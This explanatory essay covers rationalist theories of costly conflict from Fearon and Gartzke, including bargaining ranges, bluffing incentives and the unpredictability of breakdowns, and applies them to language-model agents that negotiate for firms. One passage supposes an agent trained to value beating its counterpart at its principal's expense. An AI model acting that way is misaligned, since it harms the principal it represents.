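# Private information as a cause of conflict: why outbreaks are hard to predict and hard to diagnose

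## Why costly conflict is a puzzle and how private information can cause it

Private information is anything relevant to the outcome of a dispute that one party knows and the other does not. A government knows better than its rival how many casualties its public will tolerate, and a firm knows better than its union how long it could survive a strike. Economists and political scientists use such gaps in knowledge to explain why parties fight wars, call strikes or walk away from a sale when some settlement would have left both better off. The same explanation now matters for AI agents, here meaning programs built on language models that negotiate for a person or firm (their "principal"). Whether an outsider can predict failures to settle, or diagnose them afterwards, depends on how private information causes them.

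### The $100 example

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that war is puzzling because both sides suffer losses they could have avoided by reaching an agreement. When a war ends, the two sides hold some division of whatever they fought over, and both would have done better to agree on that division at the start. The lack of a world government leaves states free to use force, but it doesn't explain why they failed to agree. Two states that want the same land may each expect to gain more from war than they would lose. That makes war better than getting nothing, but each state still has reason to prefer a deal that gives it the same gain without the losses.

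Fearon's illustration is a quarrel over $100. If the two parties agree on a split, they keep what they agreed. Either of them can fight instead, in which case each has an even chance of winning the whole sum and each pays $20 for the fight. Fighting is therefore worth

0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30

to each party. That $30 is each party's reservation value, the worst settlement it would accept rather than fight. Any split that gives both of them more than $30 is better for both than fighting, and in whole dollars these splits run from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. Together they make up the bargaining range. The range is $40 wide, which is exactly the money that a fight would burn.

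The range still exists when the odds are uneven, but the stronger party gets a better deal. If the first party wins with probability 0.7, fighting is worth $50 to it and $10 to its opponent, so both prefer any split that gives the first party between $50 and $90 to fighting. More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be the first party's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the two parties' costs of fighting. The range for the first party's share runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, cut off at 0 and 1, and it is never empty if fighting costs either party anything.

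The result assumes that the parties can divide the prize finely, that they are not risk-seeking, and that they understand there is one true probability of winning, even if they are unsure what it is. Fearon thought none of these assumptions was very demanding.

One could object to the last assumption. If each party is certain that it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 gives both $80. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin with this kind of disagreement about relative strength. Fearon replied by drawing on the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not. Fearon allowed that people with the same facts might reach different conclusions simply because the problem is hard. He counted that as a failure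 of reasoning, but suspected that it might be a more common source of such disagreements than secret military information.

### Hiding one party's cost

Now suppose one party, the proposer, makes a single demand, and the other, the responder, either accepts it or fights. If the proposer knows that the responder's cost of fighting is $20, it can demand $69 and leave $31. The responder accepts because fighting is worth only $30 to it, so the two sides reach an unequal split without fighting.

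In the same example, private information can cause a fight if the responder's cost is either $20 or $5 and only the responder knows which. Game theorists call these two possibilities the responder's types. For the low-cost type, fighting is worth $50 − $5 = $45. If the proposer demands $54, the responder is left with $46, which either type will accept. If the proposer demands $69 instead, it gets $15 more from the high-cost type, but the low-cost type fights. The larger demand has a higher expected payoff when the proposer thinks the low-cost type is unlikely enough.

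Sometimes the proposer loses the bet and the two sides fight. The fight is worth $30 to the proposer and $45 to the responder, so both would have done better with a split of $54 and $46. This is a breakdown, because they fought even though the bargaining range was not empty. Neither side made a mistake or wished the other harm. The proposer took a sensible gamble, and the responder refused an offer that was worse than fighting.

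Fearon proved the general version, in which the responder's cost of fighting can take any value in a continuous range. A larger demand raises both the risk of war and the proposer's gain if the responder gives way. Under broad conditions, the proposer's best demand carries some risk of war, provided its own cost of fighting is not too high.

### Why a statement is not enough

Asking the responder about its cost would not help the proposer. A low-cost responder would truthfully answer $5, but a high-cost responder would give the same answer, because being believed would raise its share from $31 to $46. The proposer therefore learns nothing from the answer and makes the same demand it would have made without asking. Fearon showed that, in general, announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war if they cost nothing to make and the proposer does not choose its demand at random.

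The explanation requires both private information and this incentive to misrepresent it. Without the incentive, the low-cost responder would state its cost, the proposer would believe it, and the two would settle at $54 and $46. Fearon objected that older accounts attributed conflict to a state misjudging its opponent's willingness to fight and went no further. States that can talk could correct such a misjudgment by sharing their private information, so what needs explaining, he wrote, is "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure."

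The crisis of July 1914 was one of his examples. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Russia would have used the same words if it had been bluffing, and they had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

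Revealing private information can also weaken the side that reveals it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about 50 percent if it attacked at once. Part of the difference came from good Japanese intelligence and a plan built on it. Japan could not have explained its confidence without giving away the plan and so weakening its position.

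A state can make a claim believable by mobilising troops, or its leader can make a public threat that would be humiliating to abandon. Such signals are credible because a bluffer would hesitate to send them, largely for fear of making war more likely. Fearon concluded that costly signals do not in general remove the risk of war and may even increase it. Repeated bargaining is a less dangerous remedy, since a party that expects to bargain again may want a reputation for honesty, but many encounters are one-off.

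### Other reasons why a deal can fail

Private information is one of three explanations for conflict between rational parties that Fearon considered logically sound. Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both parties prefer to fighting fails because one cannot trust the other to keep it. For instance, a declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to demand more once it is stronger. The third is an indivisible stake, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy, which may leave no workable settlement that both parties prefer to fighting. Fearon found this explanation less convincing because the parties can usually add a payment, link the dispute to another issue or take turns.

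He set aside two further causes, and he had some reason to do so for states. But an evaluator of AI agents (a person or programme that judges agents from their recorded encounters) cannot ignore those causes.

One possible cause of costly conflict is a hostile disposition, meaning a preference for harming the other party, or for fighting as such, even when doing so leaves oneself worse off. Fearon's puzzle assumes that nobody enjoys war "for its own sake," but this may not hold for a trained agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) accordingly distinguishes conflict that is costly by the agents' own values from conflict that is costly only by human values.

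The $100 example shows why the causes are hard to tell apart. A responder that has the high cost of $20 but values the fight itself at $15 has a reservation value of $45. A responder that has a cost of $5 and places no value on fighting has the same reservation value, so the two will accept and refuse exactly the same offers. A taste for fighting worth more than $40 would eliminate the bargaining range, leaving no split that both parties prefer to a fight.

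The other is miscoordination, a breakdown that neither party intended, caused by incompatible expectations, error or chance in how an agent acts. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states able to talk to each other would go to war merely because they failed to coordinate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat miscoordination as a real risk for AI. They use the word more narrowly, for agents that share a goal and still fail to cooperate, and note that private information can contribute to this as well as to conflict between agents with different goals.

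Plain error deserves particular attention when the negotiators are language models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buying agent had private information about demand and the selling agent did not. The least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with at most 0.6% for the more capable groups. Agents that accept deals worse than no deal may well also reject deals that would leave them better off.

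### A failed purchase, and two questions about it

Firms already delegate some negotiations to agents. Liang and Xu mention that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Any one of these negotiations might fail.

Suppose a chain of cafés wants cooking oil and lets its purchasing agent pay up to $50 a case. The supplier's agent may sell for $42 or more. Both companies would be happy with $46, but neither agent knows the other's limit. The café's agent offers $44, then $47, and finally says, truthfully, that it cannot go above $50. The supplier's agent has heard this from buyers who later offered more, so it makes a last offer of $52, which the café's agent declines. The log contains only a few rounds of polite messages and no sale.

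Private information can explain this, since the supplier's agent may have risked asking a price that only a richer buyer would have paid. But the log is also consistent with other explanations. The agent may have learned in training to value beating its counterpart, even at its principal's expense. It may have miscounted the rounds and planned to come down to $48 in the next one. Or perhaps the supplier would have accepted less in return for regular orders, but its agent saw no way to hold the café to that promise.

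Real transcripts can look much like this. *Sharing the Road* (2026) describes language-model agents that bargain as drivers in traffic. In one encounter, the automated vehicle's agent privately set its bid at 0.65 but publicly claimed 0.70, and the two sides gradually reached an agreement. In another, the agents kept justifying their positions for five rounds and ended in deadlock.

Deadlock is sometimes the correct outcome. If the café's limit had been $40, no price would have suited both principals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) calls the bargaining range, the prices between the seller's limit and the buyer's, the "zone of possible agreement", and its agents have to bargain without knowing whether one exists. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing negotiating agents, also separates cases where the limits overlap from cases where no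 deal is possible. A test's designer can tell these cases apart because they set the limits, but an outsider who sees only the messages often can't.

Liang and Xu's agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations. They lost more from delay than from failing to agree, taking 2.98 rounds on average where the theoretical benchmark was 1.25. Because each round of waiting carried a penalty, the delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the gains the two parties could have shared.

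Still, some encounters do break down, which raises the questions of whether an outsider can predict which ones will and whether an outsider can tell afterwards why a particular one did. Before the outcome, the outsider knows only the public features: the stakes, the rules, the odds, the known costs and the range of possible types. An outsider might know that about one negotiation in a hundred will fail without having any idea which. Even a failure that outsiders could not predict can sometimes be explained afterwards. Someone who reads the supplier agent's instructions after the failed sale might learn a good deal about its cause, though nobody without access to them could have seen the failure coming.

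Fearon conceded that private information and the incentive to misrepresent it are always present in international politics, so their presence cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. He expected more specific models to explain the difference by showing which conditions make war more likely. Erik Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, started from Fearon's account and concluded that the difference cannot be explained for individual wars.

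## The argument that outbreaks cannot be predicted

The title of Gartzke's article refers to the error term in a statistical model. In a model of war, this is the part of the outcome not explained by measured factors such as military strength. Researchers usually hope to shrink it by measuring more. Gartzke argued that if private information causes wars, the step from crisis to war will stay in the error term however much they measure. He thought researchers might become good at anticipating crises but would probably do little better than chance at predicting which ones would become wars.

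### Why hidden reservation values do not always lead to war

In Fearon's explanation, one party does not know the other's reservation value, and the other has a reason to hide it. Gartzke gave two reasons why this situation cannot always lead to war. First, some states will receive an offer they prefer to fighting and will accept it. Second, if hiding always led to war, a state that preferred a settlement would do better to reveal its reservation value, which would remove the uncertainty.

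Uncertainty and the incentive to bluff are therefore necessary for this kind of war but not sufficient. Fearon had faulted earlier theories for showing only that states had the means and motives to fight, not why they chose fighting over a deal. Gartzke made the same criticism of Fearon. Many states hide the terms they would accept, yet remain at peace, so something else must separate them from the states that fight.

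In any one case, it's easy to say why the outcome was war or peace. A proposer that overestimates the responder's reservation value makes a generous offer and gets peace, while one that underestimates it demands too much and gets a war. But this doesn't explain why some proposers guess too low and others too high.

### What the parties know and what they do not

Suppose some factor did predict which proposers demand too much. For example, mountainous countries might have unusually low costs of fighting, which proposers tend to overestimate. Gartzke argues that proposers either know about such a factor or don't. If they know, rational proposers will demand less of mountainous countries, and the extra wars will disappear. Mountains will then explain why some countries get better terms, but not why anyone fights. If proposers don't know about the factor, it cannot influence their demands.

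The second half of this argument skips a step. A factor that proposers have overlooked cannot guide their demands, but it can still affect whether responders accept them. If proposers ignored the mountains, they would keep demanding too much, and a researcher who noticed the pattern could use terrain to predict wars.

Gartzke ruled this out by assuming rational expectations, an idea from economics that allows people to be wrong in a particular case but requires their beliefs to be right on average. A proposer with such beliefs cannot keep ignoring mountains, because its guesses would then repeatedly be wrong in the same direction. Once it has corrected every error of that kind, its remaining errors are specific to each case, and researchers can find no systematic pattern in them.

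Gartzke explained how a government could come to hold beliefs that are right on average by comparing it to an archer, who allows for whatever usually affects the arrow's flight but still doesn't hit exactly the same spot every time. The archer doesn't need to understand the physics, because aim can improve through trial and error, or through selection if good archers get more chances to shoot. But a government may face only a few serious crises in a generation, so it gets less practice than an archer, who can shoot every day.

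Opponents can also help correct excessive optimism. Gartzke noted that poker players who are too optimistic lose money to players who notice, and so learn to be cautious. Stories about great bluffs are typically about a single hand because the same bluff rarely works again. He also pointed out that a company's share price already reflects what traders know about it, so only surprises move the price. He thought an offer likewise already reflects everything the parties know about their dispute.

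### Why he set other causes aside

The argument covers only wars that private information causes. Gartzke agreed with Fearon that states can usually get around an indivisible stake with a side payment. He needed a longer argument to dismiss commitment problems.

Gartzke asked why a state that attacks another because it fears the other's growth would ever stop fighting. If the first campaign cripples the rising state, the attacker becomes the one that will be stronger in future, and its victim has no reason to trust it. If a settlement nevertheless ends the war, it must have solved the commitment problem, and states that foresaw it could have agreed on something similar without fighting. If they failed to foresee it, uncertainty is again the cause. The only commitment problems left are those with no solution, which lead to fights to the finish that states would dread and mostly avoid. He found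 some support for this in civil wars, where the parties have more trouble making agreements they can trust and more of the fighting continues to the finish.

This argument isn't conclusive, because a war can make a settlement possible by destroying the factories and armies that worried the attacker. The rising state may have had no believable way to promise the same result beforehand. Gartzke acknowledged that nobody knows what share of conflicts are preventive wars, and that he was only asserting that they are rare.

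He dismissed a strong appetite for risk as a cause of war in a similar way. A state that fought because it liked to gamble would have no reason to stop after one war, so its appetite could not explain why wars end. This argument doesn't apply to AI agents whose encounters end after a fixed number of rounds. An appetite for risk or a hostile disposition could cause a breakdown between them, because the round limit already explains why the fighting stops.

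### The shadow sample

Gartzke did not think the study of war was hopeless. Theories about power and interests are good at identifying states that will not fight, either because they have no quarrel or because they lack the means. Most pairs of states are at peace most of the time, so a statistical study can have substantial predictive power just by identifying the peaceful pairs. The remaining pairs could fight, but Gartzke saw no way to tell which of them would.

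Gartzke wrote that every set of wars within that pool has a "shadow sample" of "not wars", crises in which the same conditions held but the parties settled. The shadow sample makes it hard to learn from individual cases. A historian might argue that certain conditions lead to war and describe five wars in which they were present. If private information caused those wars, the same conditions will also have been present in crises that ended peacefully, so the five wars do not establish the claim. Finding some of those peaceful crises would not refute it either, because the theory implies that they exist. Gartzke concluded that not even a series of contrary cases could refute a rationalist theory of war.

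He therefore recommended that researchers study large samples, either all the relevant cases or a representative selection, including peaceful ones. Even then, they could learn only when war is more or less likely.

He did allow that a case study can show whether the necessary conditions were present. This exception is important because it lets a single case rule out a cause, even though one case can't show how often that cause leads to war. For example, if the records show that the proposer knew the responder's reservation value, uncertainty about that value did not cause the fight.

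### Researchers who know more than the parties

Historians sometimes learn what a government hid from its rivals, for instance that it was more determined to fight than they believed. Gartzke accepted that researchers with such information might predict a war, but denied that they could explain it. The opponent did not have the information, so it cannot have been one of the opponent's reasons for acting.

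He also doubted that researchers would often have such information in time to use it. Afterwards, they risk reasoning in a circle by inferring a state's determination from the fact that it fought and then citing that determination as the cause of the fighting.

Whether Gartzke was right to separate prediction from explanation depends on what is being explained. In the $100 example, the responder's true cost of fighting explains why a demand for $69 led to a fight with one responder and a deal with another. It does not explain why the proposer demanded $69, because the proposer did not know that cost. An evaluator who assigns AI agents their costs or price limits knows these values from the start, and so can explain an outcome that neither agent could have predicted from the information they shared.

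### Three different claims

Gartzke's conclusion combines three claims that need separate treatment:

- Nobody who has only the information that both parties share can pick out the encounters that will break down.
- No public feature of an encounter changes the risk of breakdown.
- The risk of breakdown is about one half.

He made roughly the claim about public features when he wrote that nothing leads uncertainty and bluffing "to systematically produce one outcome over another." He also wrote that states meeting the conditions for war "should fight about as often as they do not."

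Rational expectations support only the claim about picking out encounters. To see why, let *q* be the share of responders whose cost is $5 rather than $20. A demand of $54 is safe, while a demand of $69 means a fight, worth $30 to the proposer, with every low-cost responder. On average the larger demand brings in

(1 − *q*) × $69 + *q* × $30 = $69 − $39*q*

which is more than $54 as long as *q* is below about 0.38.

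Suppose one responder in ten has the low cost in one region, three in ten in a second and five in ten in a third. Proposers know these shares exactly, so their beliefs satisfy rational expectations. In the first two regions they demand $69, and the breakdown rates are 10% and 30%. In the third they demand $54 and nobody fights. The risk of a fight depends on the mix of types, which is public, and it isn't one half in any region. The risk rises with the share of low-cost responders until demanding $69 is no longer worth the gamble, then drops to zero.

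But nobody with only the shared information can predict which encounters in the first region will end in a fight, because all the responders there look the same to the proposer. If the low-cost responders looked different, the proposer would demand $54 from them and $69 from the rest, and the fights would stop. The shared information could also never make a fight certain in this example, because a proposer who was sure of a refusal would demand less. An outsider's best forecast for any single encounter in the first region is that the two sides will settle, which would be right 90% of the time but would miss every fight.

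The fight is unpredictable only to those who have just the shared information. A low-cost responder knows its own cost and can work out that the proposer's best demand is $69, so it can predict the fight before the proposer makes a demand. Gartzke wrote that the causes of war are usually unobservable beforehand, even to the participants. In a model like this one, that is true of the proposer but not of the responder.

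Gartzke thought the risk was about one half because he reasoned that if states fought more often than that, some of them must be consistently underestimating their opponents' resolve, and that if they fought less often, they must be consistently overestimating it. This assumes that a proposer with correct beliefs about its opponents will make the demand that suits the average opponent. But a rational proposer also considers how much it would lose from each kind of mistake. In the example, demanding too little from a high-cost responder loses $15, while demanding too much from a low-cost one loses $24, so the proposer has reason to be cautious even if its beliefs are correct. Gartzke's formal proof did arrive at one half, but only because of an error, which *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) corrected.

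Other parts of the article contradict the claim about public features, so it would be unfair to hold him to it. He noted that if some responders can credibly reveal how resolved they are, war becomes "less likely on the whole", because the proposer faces fewer unknown types. He also expected groups of states that are better at such signalling to fight less, and mentioned research on why democracies rarely fight each other as a place to look. These are public features that change the risk of war. He had supposed that the shadow sample was the same size as the sample of wars. After the correction there is still a shadow sample, but it need not be that size.

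### Can people with the same facts disagree?

Both Fearon and Gartzke assumed that rational parties draw the same conclusions from the same information. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner attacked this assumption in *Rationalist Explanations for War?* (2000) and restated the criticism in *Classical Realism in World Politics* (2023). He argued that thoughtful, dispassionate experts routinely look at identical information and reach very different estimates of what will happen, because they have different, often unstated, theories of how world politics works. Rational expectations models don't allow for such differences. Kirshner quotes the economist Thomas Sargent, who said of these models, "All agents inside the model, the econometrician, and God share the same model."

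He added that nobody can calculate the chance of winning a war the way you can work out that two dice will total five one time in nine.

If Kirshner is right, war doesn't require private information, because two states with the same facts but different theories could each be confident of victory. An outsider with a better theory might also forecast more accurately than the states themselves, so Gartzke's reason for thinking this impossible would fail. But Kirshner doesn't think anyone has such a theory. He wrote that leaders' choices are "impossible to predict," so he disputes Gartzke's reasoning far more than Gartzke's pessimism about forecasting.

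*The Economic Sins of Modern IR Theory and the Classical Realist Alternative* (2015) traces the assumption of rational expectations to macroeconomics and argues that the global financial crisis exposed its limits. This is a problem for Gartzke's comparison with share prices. If rational expectations are unreliable even in markets, where people trade constantly and quickly see the results, it is risky to assume that governments in a crisis have them.

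Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, answered a similar criticism by Alastair Smith and Allan Stam, who had proposed modelling states as holding different world views. Fey and Ramsay showed that two rational states can start from the same beliefs, observe the same event and still disagree. In their example, countries A and B watch a distant war in which a new weapon appears. Both start with six equally likely possibilities, and A would defeat B only in the first two. Both learn from the war that possibilities 3 and 4 are false. A can also rule out 1 and 5 from its own advisers and experience, whereas B can rule out only 1. A therefore puts its chance of defeating B at one in two, while B puts it at one in three.

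| | Possibilities left for A | A's estimate that A would win | Possibilities left for B | B's estimate that A would win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the distant war | 2, 6 | 1/2 | 2, 5, 6 | 1/3 |
| After both learn that 6 is false | 2 | 1 | 2, 5 | 1/2 |

Learning the same fact has pushed the two estimates further apart, although neither country has reasoned badly. Fey and Ramsay also objected that saying states fight because they began with different beliefs explains little, and compared it to saying that nations fight "because they like to."

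Their reply shows that disagreement between experts who have read the same reports does not disprove the rationalist account. But to show this, they had to count a country's education, culture and life experience as private information. On that definition, critics could hardly ever show that two parties had the same information, which makes the theory very hard to test. The broad definition also fits less well with Fearon's explanation, which requires a reason for concealment. A state has an obvious motive to hide its war plans, but it's less clear why it would hide the general lessons its officers learned at staff college.

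### Leaders who are wrong on average

A simpler objection is that real leaders' beliefs aren't right on average. The best recent evidence comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman. His study *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and finds the officials "overwhelmingly overconfident" and especially prone to false positives. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time.

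The survey collected individual officials' answers about the present and future state of the world, not a government's considered estimate of what a particular rival would accept. A government may correct some of its officials' errors. Friedman also found that two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance, so the errors are not hard to reduce. But it is striking that years of experience and strong incentives to be accurate had not already reduced them, since Gartzke's archer was supposed to learn from that kind of practice.

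In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) concluded that private information was not an important obstacle to a bargain in the case of the Iraq War, and that leaders in Washington and Baghdad had instead formed "self-deluding beliefs and expectations." He called for a new behavioural theory of war that would allow for such errors. His use of a single case is consistent with Gartzke's argument, because he asked whether a necessary condition was present.

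Defenders of the rationalist account can reply that they never claimed to describe biased leaders. Gartzke said that states that fail to adjust their aim are not behaving rationally and that their wars need another explanation, such as misperception. He also quoted Fearon's 1992 doctoral thesis, which said that academics could predict outcomes better than leaders only if leaders had "significant cognitive biases." Friedman's survey suggests that such biases are common.

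How much an outsider would gain depends on the kind of bias. Suppose that proposers in the $100 example are as overconfident as Friedman's officials. They are 90% sure they face a high-cost responder, but only 60% of responders have the high cost. They demand $69, and 40% of encounters end in a fight. With accurate beliefs, they would have demanded $54 and there would have been no fights. An outsider who knew about the overconfidence could predict the 40% rate of fighting, while the proposers would expect 10%. The outsider still couldn't say which encounters would end in a fight, because nothing visible separates the two types of responder. To do that, the outsider would need some sign of a low cost that proposers could see but were ignoring, like the mountains.

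## What an observer can predict in the corrected model

Gartzke based his proof on a case much like the $100 example, and Coletta and Gartzke reworked that case to get the right answer. The odds are again even and a fight again costs the proposer $20, but the responder's hidden cost is now equally likely to be any value between $0 and an upper limit *C*. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that a responder accepts a deal worth exactly as much to it as fighting.

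### The mistake in the original proof

Gartzke supposed that the proposer would aim its demand at the average responder. If *C* is $50, the average responder has a cost of $25, so fighting is worth $25 to it and the proposer would demand $75. Half of all responders have a cost below $25 and would fight, which is where the figure of one half came from.

The proposer can do better by demanding $65 instead of $75. When the proposer demands $75, half of responders accept and half fight. A fight is worth $30 to the proposer, so the average is $52.50. When the proposer demands $65, only the 30% of responders with a cost below $15 fight, and the average rises to 0.7 × $65 + 0.3 × $30 = $54.50.

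Gartzke's shortcut left out what the proposer loses when a responder refuses. This omission matters even more when *C* is only $20. A proposer who aimed at the average responder would then demand $60 and get $45 on average, although every responder would have accepted a demand of $50.

### Working out the best demand

Let *p* be the proposer's chance of winning and *a* its cost of fighting. A fight would bring the proposer 100*p* on average before costs, so it helps to write its demand as 100*p* + *m*, where *m* is the extra amount it asks for. A responder with cost *c* gets 100(1 − *p*) − *c* from fighting and 100(1 − *p*) − *m* from accepting. It therefore fights if its cost is less than *m*. Because costs spread evenly between 0 and *C*, the share of responders that fight is *m*/*C*, and the proposer's average payoff is

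(1 − *m*/*C*)(100*p* + *m*) + (*m*/*C*)(100*p* − *a*)

Raising the demand by a dollar has two effects. The proposer gets another dollar from every responder that still accepts, which is a share 1 − *m*/*C* of them. But about one responder in *C* now fights instead of accepting, and each of these costs the proposer *m* + *a*, the difference between a deal and a fight. The proposer should keep raising its demand until the gain equals the loss:

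1 − *m*/*C* = (*m* + *a*)/*C*, which gives *m* = (*C* − *a*)/2

The best demand is therefore 100*p* + (*C* − *a*)/2, and the breakdown rate is (*C* − *a*)/(2*C*), provided that *C* is greater than *a*. Otherwise even the first extra dollar isn't worth the risk, so the proposer demands exactly 100*p* and nobody fights. With even odds and a proposer's cost of $20, the results are:

| Highest possible responder's cost | Best demand | Responders that fight | Breakdown rate |
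|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $50 | None | 0% |
| $25 | $52.50 | Those with a cost below $2.50 | 10% |
| $40 | $60 | Those with a cost below $10 | 25% |
| $50 | $65 | Those with a cost below $15 | 30% |

Under these assumptions, the rate reaches one half only if fighting costs the proposer nothing. Coletta and Gartzke pointed out that in that case the proposer does best by aiming at the average responder.

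### What changes the risk

The odds of winning appear in the formula for the demand but not in the formula for the breakdown rate. If *C* is $50 and the proposer's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the proposer demands $85 instead of $65, and 30% of responders still fight. The rate stays the same because the demand rises by $20 while the value of fighting falls by $20 for every responder. A researcher comparing many such encounters would find that the stronger side gets better terms, but that relative strength doesn't affect who fights.

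This stops being true when the proposer's chance of winning is very high or very low. The proposer can't demand more than the whole prize, and with *C* at $50 it reaches that limit when its chance of winning is 0.85. At 0.9 it demands $100, only responders with a cost below $10 fight, and the rate falls to 20%. A proposer whose chance of winning is below 0.2 would rather give up than fight after a refusal, but the model doesn't allow that.

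Costs and uncertainty both affect the risk of breakdown. If *C* is $50, raising the proposer's own cost from $20 to $30 lowers the breakdown rate from 30% to 20%. Widening the range of possible responders raises the rate, as the table shows.

A prediction of one half would have been easy to check against a large sample of crises. The corrected model is harder to test because the rate it predicts depends on what a war would have cost each side, which researchers rarely know. Coletta and Gartzke gave democracies as an example. If war is especially costly for democracies, one might expect them to start fewer wars, but only if they are no more uncertain about their opponents than other states are. Proposers with a cost of $20 who face responders with costs of up to $25 fight 10% of the time. Proposers with a cost of $30 who face responders with costs of up to $50 fight 20% of the time, even though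 war costs them more, because they are more uncertain about the responders' costs.

### Rates and single cases

An outsider who knows the costs can forecast the rate of fighting well. With *C* at $50, about 300 of every 1,000 encounters will end in a fight. For any single encounter, the best guess is still a settlement, which is right 70% of the time. Predicting fights in a randomly chosen 30% of encounters, and settlements in the rest, would be right only 58% of the time.

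Someone who knows the responder's cost is always right, because the responders that fight are exactly those with a cost under $15.

Partial information helps too, but only if the proposer doesn't have it. Suppose an outsider learns whether the responder's cost is above or below $25, while the proposer doesn't know and demands $65 from everyone. In the low-cost half, 60% of responders fight, and in the high-cost half none do. The outsider who predicts a fight for the first group and a settlement for the second is right 80% of the time.

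If the proposer gets the same clue, it will demand $52.50 from the low-cost half and $75 from the high-cost half. Only 10% of the low-cost half then fight, and the overall breakdown rate falls from 30% to 5%. The outsider's best guess is now a settlement in both groups, so the clue no longer helps pick out the fights, as Gartzke argued.

### How much depends on beliefs

Assuming that costs are spread evenly over a range simplifies the algebra, but real costs may not be. Coletta and Gartzke warned that another distribution, even an equally plausible one, would change the prediction. An extreme case shows how much. Let the responder's cost be $0 with probability *q* and $50 otherwise. The two sides are equally likely to win, and the proposer's cost is still $20.

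Fighting is worth $50 to the zero-cost responder and nothing to the other. The proposer can demand $50, which both accept, or $100, which only the high-cost responder accepts. The larger demand brings in

(1 − *q*) × $100 + *q* × $30 = $100 − $70*q*

on average, which is more than $50 as long as *q* is below 5/7, or about 0.71. If *q* is 0.5, the proposer takes the risk and half of the encounters end in a fight. The responder's lowest, highest and average costs are the same here as in the last row of the table, where the rate was 30%.

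If *q* is 0.6, the proposer still takes the risk and 60% of encounters break down, so an outsider's best guess for a single encounter is a fight. The proposer avoids the risk if *q* is 0.75, and there are no fights. Near the threshold, an outsider who misjudges *q* by a few percentage points could predict that seven encounters in ten will break down when none will.

### When both sides hide their values

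So far only the responder has had private information, but in the failed purchase of cooking oil, neither the café's agent nor the supplier's agent knew the other's limit. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed this kind of bargain in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, with a buyer and a seller each submitting a sealed offer. *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes a version in which they trade at the midpoint of the two offers if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's.

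Suppose the item's value to the buyer and the seller's cost of giving it up are independent, and each is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. The buyer does better by bidding less than its full value. Bidding a dollar below that value saves it 50 cents on every trade that still happens, and loses it only a few trades that were barely worth making. The seller has the same reason to ask for more than its cost.

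Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither party could gain by changing only its own. If each party's offer rises in a straight line with its value, the equilibrium is:

- The buyer bids two thirds of its value plus $8.33.
- The seller asks for two thirds of its cost plus $25.

The bid meets the asking price only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by $25 or more. If the buyer's value is $80 and the seller's cost is $50, the buyer bids $61.67, the seller asks $58.33, and they trade at $60. With the same seller, a buyer with a value of $70 bids only $55 and they don't trade, although any price between $50 and $70 would have suited both.

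The worthwhile trades form a triangle with sides of $100, and the trades that happen form a similar triangle with sides of $75. The smaller triangle has (3/4)² = 9/16 of the larger one's area, so 7/16 of the worthwhile trades, or about 44%, fail. These are the trades with the least to gain, so the parties lose only about 16% of the total gains available.

Neither party can foresee the breakdown here, whereas the responder in the $100 example could foresee the fight. A buyer with a value of $70 knows only that it will get a deal if the seller's cost is $45 or less, which gives it a 45% chance. An outsider who sees no deal can't assume that a worthwhile one was missed, because in about 70% of the failures the item was worth less to the buyer than to the seller and there was nothing to agree on.

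The same rules also have other equilibria. Suppose everyone treats $50 as the going price. A buyer bids $50 if it values the item at more than that and $0 otherwise, while a seller asks for $50 if its cost is lower and $100 otherwise. Neither can gain by bidding or asking differently. Half of the worthwhile trades now fail, and they are not the same ones that failed before. A buyer at $55 and a seller at $45 now trade when previously they would not have, while a buyer at $90 and a seller at $60 no longer do. An outsider who knew the rules and the exact range of values could still be wrong about how often trades fail, because they might not know which equilibrium the parties follow.

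### What holds under any rules

Since so much depends on how the parties bargain, it would help to know what holds regardless. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, looked for results that do not depend on who makes offers, in what order, or whether a mediator takes part. Most of their results require only that agreements are voluntary, meaning that either side can fight if it prefers that to the settlement.

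The proof that no bargaining rules can guarantee peace relies on the revelation principle, a result in game theory. For any bargaining rules and any equilibrium under them, we can imagine a clerk who asks each side for its private information and then carries out the outcome that equilibrium would have produced. A side that lied to the clerk would get the outcome meant for a side with different private information. It could have got that outcome under the original rules by acting as such a side would, and it chose not to, so it has no reason to lie to the clerk. An honest clerk could therefore produce any outcome that the parties could reach under some set of rules, so it is enough to show that no such clerk can guarantee peace.

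Their first results cover cases where the costs of fighting are hidden but both sides know the odds of winning. They mention Britain in the 1930s, which knew a good deal about German armaments but not how far Hitler would go. Under any bargaining rules, a lower cost of fighting never reduces a party's risk of war or how well it expects to do overall.

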